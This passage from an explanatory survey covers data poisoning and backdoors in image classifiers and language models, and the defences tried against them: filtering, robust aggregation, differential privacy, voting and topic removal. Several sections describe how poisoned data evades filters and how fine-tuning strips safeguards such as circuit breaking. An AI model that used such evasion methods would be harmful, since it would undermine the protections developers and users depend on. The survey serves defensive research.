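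The paper's other demonstration needs no change to the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. Earlier research similarly found that adding antlers to pictures makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label them "deer". These are backdoors by most definitions, even though nobody planted them.

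Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell triggers from natural features. If photographers took the same pictures of cats in hats an attacker would have made, the natural and poisoned datasets would be identical, and a filter would have to treat them the same way. This reasoning resembles Feldman's argument about singletons.

Every filter therefore relies on some assumption, and each assumption can fail:

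| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's representation | The attacker designs the poison so that the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | The trigger has another form, like the hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels and do help |
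| Every important natural feature occurs in more examples than the attacker can alter | Some important features are rare |

The last assumption underlies defences that combine the votes of many models to guarantee that a few poisoned examples cannot change the answer. Khaddaj and colleagues cite Feldman's work as a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Defences that reject honest users

In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices. Each user sends an updated model to a central server, which combines the updates without seeing the users' data. For protection, some servers use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates. One such method, Krum, accepts only the update closest to the others, and its variant Multi-Krum accepts several.

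*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks on inputs that are rare but easy to classify. In one experiment, the attacker taught an image classifier to label one airline's planes as trucks. Hardly any honest users had pictures of these planes, so little in their updates contradicted the wrong label. Two defences, Krum and Multi-Krum, stopped the simplest version of this attack, in which the attacker changed only the training data. Versions in which the attacker also controlled the size of its update got past all five defences tested.

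Ten honest users then received some of the plane pictures. Krum never accepted an update from them, and Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round. In another test, one honest user had 588 extra pictures of a different airline's planes, all correctly labelled "airplane". Krum rejected updates from both the attacker and this user, so the backdoor failed, but the final model was poor at recognising that airline's planes. Without Krum, the model learned to recognise those planes but also acquired the backdoor.

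Rejecting honest users with unusual pictures can also make the attack easier. Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened as honest users held more of the rare pictures, because training on the correct labels partly erased it. A server that rejects everyone with pictures of unusual planes also rejects the correctly labelled ones that would have weakened the backdoor.

### Can robust training avoid filtering?

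A developer might hope to avoid the problem by leaving the poison in the data and using a training method that resists it. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain conditions, this is no easier than filtering. They compare two tasks:

- Filtering: delete enough poisoned examples that training on the rest gives a robust classifier.
- Robust learning: produce a robust classifier from the contaminated data by any method.

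A classifier is robust here if it nearly always labels new inputs correctly, even after an attacker adds any of the allowed triggers. Manoj and Blum prove that an algorithm for robust learning can be turned into one for filtering out poisoned examples, and vice versa. Robust learning helps with filtering because the trigger doesn't change a robust classifier's predictions. Those predictions will therefore differ from the false labels on poisoned examples, and the developer can use the mismatches to find them.

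Manoj and Blum keep their earlier assumptions about the model class and the triggers, and add several conditions:

- Poisoned examples make up at most a third of the data when going from filtering to robust learning, and at most a sixth in the other direction.
- The learner knows which triggers are allowed.
- There is enough clean data, and a version of the VC dimension that takes triggers into account is finite.
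- The two tasks are equally hard to *compute* only if the learner can efficiently find the model with the fewest errors under the worst allowed trigger. This is possible for some linear classifiers but may be infeasible for other models.

The theorem also assumes that poisoned examples have false labels, so it doesn't cover the cats in hats.

The filter in the theorem may delete up to a tenth of the clean examples, and the theorem doesn't restrict which ones. They could all come from the long tail. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that a filter can remove poison without also removing useful rare data.

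### What can give poison away

The case against filtering is weaker than the examples so far suggest, because a backdoor usually depends on the combined effect of its poisoned examples, which can make them detectable.

Khaddaj and colleagues base a detector on this idea. They define the strength of a feature as the change in a model's output, on examples with the feature, when the training set contains one more such example. If g(k) is the average output with k of these examples in the training data, the strength is

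s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For a successful backdoor, g is low when k = 0 and high when all the poisoned examples are present, so it must rise in between. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that g rises faster for the backdoor than for any other feature with the same number of examples.

To find such a feature without knowing what it was, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training picture affected predictions on every other. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported correct predictions on one another, deleted the pictures that appeared most often in these groups, and retrained.

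The tests covered eight attacks, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. Before filtering, accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. Filtering with the new detector raised it to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases, while filtering with spectral signatures left it below 35% in three. An older method, based on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better than the new detector in six cases but worse in the other two.

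The detector still deleted a lot of clean data. It removed a tenth of the training set in seven cases and a fifth in the eighth, even when only 1.5% was poisoned, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Strong features can also be useful. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional picture quickly improves accuracy. A backdoor can also have so many examples that one more makes no difference. In the one case of the eight where this happened, the method worked only after the team trained its models on smaller subsets.

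How fast the network learns an example is another clue, and it takes less computation to check. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. This happens because a rule such as "star means heron" is easier to learn than what a heron looks like. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data.

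Their defence exaggerates this difference. Early in training, whenever the loss on a picture falls below 0.5, the method pushes it back up. Clean pictures tend to stay near that level, but poisoned ones still fall below it. The method then sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss and uses them to train the network against the backdoor. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. On data with no poison, it lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%. One likely reason the drop is small is that pictures a network learns quickly tend to be typical ones, and the training set has plenty of those.

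This filter flags examples with unusually low loss, while the filters described earlier flag those with high loss. Which approach is right depends partly on the number of poisoned examples. Li, Koren and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned pictures in their main tests, while Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used about 50 in some of theirs and note that a handful of poisoned examples may not be easy to learn. Li, Koren and colleagues also note that some attacks work with only 50 or 100 examples. Their defence was less effective against triggers that blend into the picture.

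*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests two filters on poisoned training data for language models. The first flags text with high perplexity. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in another, which is worse than deleting documents at random. The second flags examples with high loss after some training on the poisoned data. Almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones, so flagging low loss instead would have separated the two almost perfectly. This supports the idea that models learn backdoors quickly, but the developer would have had to know to look for low loss.

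### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows what a filter looks for can try to make poisoned examples that lack it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that many attacks leave poisoned and clean examples in separate clusters, but also showed that an attack can succeed without this separation. A filter that works well against existing attacks may therefore fail against attacks designed to evade it.

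*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on data that gave language models a hidden preference, although no single example looked suspicious. Two filters that caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset caught at most 6% of this poison, even when given a description of how it was made, and they flagged harmless data about as often. However, in most of these experiments the researchers poisoned the whole fine-tuning dataset, and the effect depended on the share of data that was poisoned, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The results show that filters can miss nearly all of the poison, but not that a few hundred such documents would be enough to give a model the preference.

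Attackers may be limited in how well they can hide a trigger, because one that is harder for a filter to notice may also be harder for the model to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues rely on this when they tie their definition of strength to the backdoor's success. But the limit applies to the poisoned examples as a group, and a filter that judges documents one at a time can miss what they have in common.

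### Information from outside the dataset

These limits apply to a learner that sees only the examples and their labels, but developers often know more. If 250 documents with the same odd phrase came from three websites registered in the same week, their origin is suspicious even if nothing in the wording is. Likewise, a photograph of a heron in fog is more credible if it came from a member who has sent in good pictures for years. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records of origin (provenance) with checks on the whole dataset and on the finished model.

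Developers can also filter documents by topic, without relying on rarity. A person or another model can recognise instructions for making a weapon whether they occur once or a thousand times. This works less well for a data-poisoning trigger that has no meaning outside the attack.

Even a few verified examples can make a filter much more accurate. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares suspect pictures with verified ones. When the verified clean pictures covered all the classes evenly, the filter needed only two verified poisoned pictures to find most of the rest in three attacks, and it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean pictures. When the verified clean pictures were a random sample, it needed about five poisoned ones and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures.

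Outside information therefore has to cover rare cases too. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect filters that rely on a small clean sample to keep deleting rare groups, because a random sample of 10 to 1,000 examples will contain few members of those groups. They suggest using a carefully balanced sample instead, but someone would have to find and check enough rare examples to build one. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that finding some clean examples is easier than finding the poisoned ones, because there are so many more clean examples. But the clean examples that are easiest to find will usually be typical ones, which are of little use for judging whether an unusual picture is genuine.

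Provenance records can also be too coarse. For the web comments that Graf and colleagues studied, a record of each document's source site would show a legitimate site, so the developer would need to know who wrote each part of the page.

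## Training methods that limit the influence of any one example

A developer can limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them by choosing a training method in which no small set of examples changes the model much. Differential privacy does this with random noise, voting splits the data among many models and combines their votes, and truncation caps how much each example can contribute. These methods also limit what the model learns from useful rare examples, so it does worse on rare cases.

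### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one training example barely changes the distribution of trained models. Let M be a training algorithm that involves chance, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

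A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. Developers usually set it below one divided by the number of training examples.

The definition puts a ceiling on the memorization score. Let S be the set of models that label the foggy heron correctly, and let p be the chance of getting such a model when the photograph is left out. With the photograph, the chance is at most e^ε · p + δ. Subtracting p gives

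mem(x) ≤ (e^ε − 1)p + δ.

With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Models trained without the foggy heron labelled it correctly 10% of the time, so models trained with it can do so at most about 27% of the time. This limits its score to about 0.17, compared with 0.85 under ordinary training. If the chance without the photograph were 1%, the limit would be about 0.017. Applying the definition to wrong answers as well shows that, with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no example can score above about 0.46, whatever the chance of a correct label without it. That is below 0.5, Feldman's suggested cut-off for calling a label memorized.

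The ceiling rises quickly with ε. At ε = 8, which researchers often use, it is above 0.999, so the guarantee no longer rules out memorizing a label. It can still rule out reproducing a long random number that occurs once, because a model trained without the number has almost no chance of producing it. Under the guarantee, including the number in training can multiply that chance by at most about 3,000, which still leaves it close to zero.

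### Why the guarantee is empty against 250 poisons

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend the guarantee to several examples by changing them one at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by e^(kε). If a model trained on clean data has the backdoor with probability p, then after an attacker adds k poisoned examples the probability is at most

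e^(kε) · p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Suppose p is one in a million, ε = 1 and δ is negligible. With 13 poisoned examples, the bound is 44%. With 14, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. With the 250 documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the multiplier has 109 digits.

A useful bound for 250 examples needs kε to be around 1, which means ε = 1/250. The chance of a backdoor could then rise from one in a million to at most 2.7 in a million. With the same setting, one correctly labelled photograph of a heron in fog could raise accuracy on such pictures from 10% to at most 10.04%, five could raise it to 10.2%, and 250 to 27%. The definition covers every set of 250 examples, so any setting that guarantees 250 bad examples can't teach the model something new also guarantees the same for 250 good ones.

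### Protection beyond the guarantee

Differential privacy bounds the damage that altered examples can do in the worst case, and actual protection may be better. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of differentially private learner, both simple models with convex loss functions. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the bound allows. A better attack might come closer to the bound.

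For neural networks, the standard private method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each update goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. For each one, calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the model's error on it.
3. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a limit C. This is called clipping.
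4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the model.

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start, shows how the noise affects groups of different sizes. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 updates, each on about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with noise of 0.61C in every direction. The dataset has about 12.7 billion such sequences, so training used each one about four times. Over all of training, one sequence can push the model at most 4C in any direction, while the noise adds up to about 0.61C × √100,000, or 194C. Five similar sequences can push it 20C, still far less than the noise. But 250 poisoned sequences all pushing the same way could push it about 1,000C, five times the noise.

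This calculation is rough, because step sizes and useful directions change during training, but it suggests that enough noise to hide an example that appears only once may not stop a backdoor. Sinha and colleagues did not test the model for backdoors, but they did test it for verbatim memorization on about a million training samples. They found none, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorized some.

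The differential privacy guarantee, with ε = 2, applies to one sequence. The training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a short document that appears seven times, the guarantee's multiplier on the probability of any training outcome is therefore e^14, or about 1.2 million.

In a much smaller experiment, noise kept a model from learning repeated examples too. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30 it needed 60 copies per pass, and with ε = 13 or less it did not learn even those. The formal guarantee at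 ε = 13 would have allowed 60 copies to multiply the chance of recall by as much as e^780. The training set was tiny, which makes the noise relatively large, so the 60-copy figure would not carry over to a large model. The noise could plausibly have blocked 60 poisoned examples as well, but it also kept the model from learning facts repeated that often.

### What private training costs rare groups

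*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) first showed that DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for underrepresented groups. In one test, a gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than without DP-SGD.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a test in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on the underrepresented one. But it also found that the minority group did not always lose more accuracy on two datasets of personal records.

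Clipping and noise both affect unusual examples and small groups more. The model predicts unusual examples badly, so they tend to have large gradients, and clipping shrinks those gradients more. The noise is the same for every group, but a small group has fewer gradients to offset it. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, prove an upper bound on the error of a small image network in which the part due to noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. That part also grows when the features that identify the group are weak. Consistent with this, their private classifier for handwritten digits made many of its mistakes on badly written ones, even though no class of digit was rare.

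Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, compared typical and atypical test pictures. They ranked digits and CIFAR-10 pictures by how much each added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on both ends of the ranking, but networks trained with differential privacy at ε = 8 were markedly less accurate on the atypical end. According to their theory, when features shared by the whole class are weak, a network can still classify a picture by details it has memorized from similar ones, but the noise added in private training interferes with those details more than with the shared features. With enough noise, adding more atypical training examples stops improving the theory's bound on the error.

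Tuning settings such as the learning rate specifically for private training does not reliably remove the extra loss for some groups, although earlier research had suggested it would. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this at ε = 5 on records and images, and found that tuning often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not always remove the differences between groups. Those differences also depended on the dataset and the measure, so a group could lose more accuracy than others without losing more on another performance measure.

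Groups for which the model is less accurate can also get weaker privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) reports that the average ε for individual CIFAR-10 pictures was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. Long gradients explain this too. A picture whose gradient reaches the clipping limit has as much influence as the method allows, while one with a shorter gradient has less influence and so gets a stronger guarantee than the official one.

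Language models trained this way lose factual knowledge in particular. On a test of everyday social reasoning, VaultGemma scored 46%, close to the 49% scored by Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 scored 40%. Gemma 3 also had different training data and a newer training recipe, so private training may not explain the whole gap.

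Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma and Gemma 3 write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of their claims that matched Wikipedia. On recent scientific topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL, an old model, reached 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles on these topics did not exist when it was trained. VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles but apparently gained little from them. It also made false claims in place of the facts it had not learned, rather than just omitting them.

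### Voting over separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits influence without adding noise. The method divides the training data into k parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on each new picture. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding a poisoned example can't move any other example to a different part. Training is deterministic, so the same part always produces the same model.

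One added or removed example therefore changes one model, and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂)/2,

rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Suppose 500 models vote on a picture, 300 for "heron" and 150 for "duck". No attacker can change the answer with 75 examples or fewer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

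*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. Voting would therefore not help against a trigger such as the tennis ball, which fools even ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

A certificate against 250 poisoned examples requires a lead of 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 500 models, and with exactly 500 they must all agree. With 250 models, the largest possible certificate covers 125 poisoned examples.

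The same arithmetic can make the method less accurate on rare cases. If the bird club has five photographs of herons in fog and trains 250 models, at most five of the models will have seen one. The other 245 must classify a new foggy heron based on their training on other birds, and if they label it "pigeon", that label wins the vote. More generally, an answer with a certificate of five would stay the same if any five training examples were removed, so it can't depend on a group of five or fewer. A prediction that depends on a single memorized example never receives a certificate.

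Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many training pictures can be added or removed with half the test pictures still classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Training pictures per model | Accuracy without poison | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
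| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, the method guarantees correct answers for more than half the test pictures even against 250 poisoned examples, and accuracy stays above 93%. Feldman and Zhang found very little memorization on MNIST, so the method has less accuracy to lose there. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only nine changes to the training data, and accuracy is 70%, compared with 89% for the undefended network in the experiments by Li, Koren and colleagues. Using more models raises the maximum number of changes the method can guarantee against, but leaves each model with less data. Beyond some point the models disagree so often that the guarantees cover fewer changes. These results support the doubt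 that Khaddaj and colleagues raised about relying only on common features.

Better ways of combining models may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisons. If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible. For a kind of picture that occurs five times in N examples, a learner needs about N/5 examples to get even one, so the limit for that kind of picture is around five poisons.

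Voting can also provide differential privacy if the developer adds noise to the vote count. According to the survey *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a method of this type, like DP-SGD, lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others, but the differences are smaller at similar levels of privacy. They are smallest with an intermediate number of models.

### Capping extreme examples

Truncation limits each example's contribution to a cut-off. Clipping in DP-SGD is one form of it, but truncation without noise gives no privacy guarantee. Halder and colleagues calculated the best cut-off in a regression problem simple enough to solve. The model has to learn many separate weights, and each training example carries information about one of them. The strength U of a clean example's signal has a heavy tail,

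Pr[U > t] = t^(−q),

so a small q means that a few extreme examples carry much of the signal. A share r of the examples is poisoned, and each has a false label that is wrong by an amount proportional to the cut-off c. A higher cut-off keeps more of the signal from extreme examples, but it also gives each poisoned example more influence.

What this trade-off costs depends on how much data there is for each weight. If there are only a few examples per weight, poison reaches a share of the weights proportional to r. Too few clean examples are there to outweigh it, so it shifts each of those weights by an amount proportional to c. The extra squared error is, with constants K and L,

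K·c^(−q) + L·r·c².

The first term is the signal lost to the cut-off and the second is the damage from poison. Their sum is smallest when c scales as r^(−1/(q+2)), and the extra error is then proportional to r^(q/(q+2)).

With many examples per weight, each weight receives both clean and poisoned examples. The clean ones dilute the poison, which shifts every weight by only about r·c. The extra error becomes

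(A·c^(−(q−1)) + B·r·c)²,

with constants A and B. The best cut-off now grows as r^(−1/q), and the extra error is proportional to r^(2−2/q). For q = 3, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Few examples per weight | Many examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of r | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Best cut-off when the poisoned share falls to a hundredth | 2.5 times higher | 4.6 times higher |
| Extra error when the poisoned share falls to a hundredth | 16 times lower | 460 times lower |

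When data are scarce, making poison rarer therefore helps much less. The order reverses when the tails are very heavy (q below about 1.24). In both cases, a developer would need to know r and q to choose the best cut-off.

These exponents measure damage to performance on clean data. A backdoor can leave that performance almost unchanged, so the theory gives no estimate of how well truncation would stop one.

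Halder and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in language models even without a deliberate cut-off. A model learns some directions in parameter space quickly and others slowly, so the slow ones are still partly unlearned when training stops. Training for longer captures more of the remaining signal but also lets poison accumulate in those directions. This could explain the power law they measured for corrupted training text, but the explanation depends on assumptions about the training process that they have not established.

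### When the cost is avoidable

Pretraining on public data helps if the data already covers the rare cases. In an experiment by Xu and Chen, a pretrained network reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after private fine-tuning. When they rotated the pictures used for fine-tuning and testing, accuracy fell to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Rotation is an artificial change, but hospital scans or pictures of a rare bird may differ from public photographs by at least as much.

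Ramesh and colleagues found the same limit for facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining. For articles about recent AI systems, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, so the model gained little or nothing from the new articles, though it kept what it had learned in pretraining. The developer therefore has to get rare knowledge from the public data, where nothing limits the influence of rare examples, whether useful or poisoned.

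Voting also benefits from shared data, if the developer can trust it. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi assume that an attacker can change labels but not pictures. All the models use features learned from all the unlabelled pictures, and only the labels are divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each using the labels of 50 pictures, accuracy was 89.0%, and half the test pictures were certified against 392 false labels. Good shared features evidently prevent most of the overall loss of accuracy from dividing the labels. Levine and Feizi did not report accuracy on rare pictures, and the guarantee fails if the attacker can add pictures.

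Collecting more examples of each rare group also works for all three methods. A larger group contributes more gradients relative to the noise, reaches more of the voting models and dilutes the poison in Halder and colleagues' problem. Copying existing examples is not a substitute, because under differential privacy copies weaken the guarantee for the original as e^(kε), and in the voting method identical examples all go to the same model. Once a group of genuine examples is large enough to influence the model, a group of poisoned examples of the same size may influence it as well.

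There is less evidence on larger models. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier and expect better methods to narrow the gap. They used trial runs at several model sizes to predict how well private training would work, but they report benchmark scores only for the final 1-billion-parameter model. In Halder and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, both the constant and the exponent of the power law rose with model size, so heavy poisoning harmed larger models more, but the harm shrank faster as the poisoned share fell. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn things that follow patterns, such as herons in fog. But for an arbitrary fact like the obscure painter's date of birth, a larger model trained with the same guarantee has the same ceiling on its memorization score.

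## Removing rare harmful behaviours

Limiting the influence of every example is an inefficient way to prevent one bad behaviour. A developer who knows the behaviour could instead find the training data that cause it, delete them and retrain. This works well for some behaviours and badly for others, depending on how they arose.

### Three origins of a behaviour

An unwanted behaviour can come from a few memorized examples, from many examples, or from generalization from data that don't contain the behaviour. Suppose the bird club adds a chatbot to its app. The chatbot might reveal a member's home address because one newsletter in its training data printed it. It might insult users because thousands of forum posts in the data contain insults. Or it might suggest insurance fraud, although nothing in the data mentions fraud, because the club fine-tuned it on careless advice about bird feeders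 and this made its behaviour worse in general.

The memorization score extends to behaviours. For a behaviour B, a fixed source of prompts and a set S of suspect training examples,

score(B, S) = rate of B when trained with S − rate of B when trained without S,

where both rates are averages over many training runs. Suppose models trained with the newsletter reveal the address in 60% of answers about that member, and models trained without it never do. The newsletter's score is then 0.6, and leaving it out solves the problem. If 5,000 forum posts together raise the rate of insults from 0.1% to 2%, their joint score is 0.019, but a single post scores almost zero, so the club has to find most of them. With the fraud, the examples that show the behaviour form an empty set, which scores zero. The feeder advice has a high score, but nobody searching the data for fraud would suspect it.

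Retraining without S lowers the rate of the unwanted behaviour by the score of S, which may not bring the rate to zero. In Feldman and Zhang's retraining experiment, accuracy on the matched test pictures fell but stayed well above zero, because the remaining training pictures still gave the network some basis for the right answer. An unwanted behaviour can likewise survive the deletion of S if the remaining training examples also support it.

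### When a few examples are responsible

That experiment is also good evidence that deletion works on memorized cases, since almost all of the lost accuracy was on the matched pictures. Feldman and Zhang deleted useful knowledge, but harmful knowledge that depends on equally few examples should disappear in the same way.

Finding the examples is the hard part of removing them from the data. The club can search its data for a known address in seconds, but if it doesn't know what the chatbot might reveal, it doesn't know what to search for. Once a model has trained on the newsletter, removing the newsletter's influence without retraining is a separate and harder problem.

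One might conclude from Feldman's theorem that an accurate chatbot has to pick up rare harmful behaviours along with rare useful knowledge. The theorem doesn't show this. It concerns labels in classification, and applying it to the conduct of a chatbot takes several further steps, all of them conjecture:

- Predicting the next word has to resemble classification with a long tail of small groups. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu give a plausible argument for this, but no proof for real text.
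- The harmful behaviour has to come from rare examples, and not from common ones or from generalization.
- Text that the model memorized in pretraining has to affect how it acts in a conversation, even after further training has changed its answers.
- The developer has to be unable to distinguish the harmful examples from the useful ones.

The last step is the most doubtful, because a person or a classifier can often recognise harmful text by its meaning. Even if all four steps held, the theorem would only show that ignoring singletons in bulk reduces accuracy, and a developer could still drop a few known bad examples with almost no effect on accuracy.

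### Filtering a topic out of the training data

Knowledge of a dangerous subject usually comes from many documents, so a developer has to remove the whole subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used questions on related but harmless biology as a stand-in for measuring the dangerous knowledge.

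The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. The stricter version deleted all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a final training stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and classified nearly half of them as harmless, so this version deleted only 4.96% of that stage's text. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

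The filtered models did no better than chance on the target questions when they judged possible answers one at a time. On multiple-choice questions they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. This suggests that filtering kept the knowledge out of the model, while circuit breaking only suppressed it.

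The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. But these tests mostly cover common facts, so they could miss the loss of rare, useful ones from the harmless documents that the filter deleted. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much data may have effects that standard tests do not measure. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when a prompt included one, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

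A filter's misses matter more for widely repeated facts. If a filter catches each relevant document with 99% probability, independently of the others, it has a 99% chance of removing a fact that appears in one document, but only a 5% chance of completely removing a fact that appears in 300. On average, three of those 300 documents remain. Whether a model can learn the fact from three copies depends on how readily it memorizes, and larger models tend to need fewer repetitions.

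*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises the same concern. The paper studies removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suppresses the target ability with less harm to other abilities. This advantage grew with model size in its experiments, but the paper warns that the trend could reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter. It calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Another approach is to let the model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to weights that the developer can remove.

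### When some bad data help

Deleting examples of a behaviour can also make the behaviour harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity on one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

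| Correction after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The toxic data therefore have a behaviour score of about +8 points without correction and about −17 points with strong steering. The same examples can cause a behaviour or help prevent it, depending on what the developer does after pretraining, so a behaviour score is only meaningful for a stated, complete training procedure.

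Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues suspect that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity along similar directions to unrelated concepts, so that steering disturbs those concepts too. Consistent with this, a rare feature in a tiny artificial network became easier to separate from other features as its share of the data grew. In the language models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity from the internal activity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

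Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on toxic data. A fairer comparison uses weak steering of that model, which did little damage and still gave lower toxicity (16.3) than strong steering of the clean model (19.8). On a second set of prompts, however, weak steering gave higher toxicity (20.1) than strong steering of the clean model (13.3). Adding more than 10% toxic data reduced the benefit of steering. Anyone who can run the model without steering gets the more toxic version, which is a serious drawback if the developer publishes the weights.

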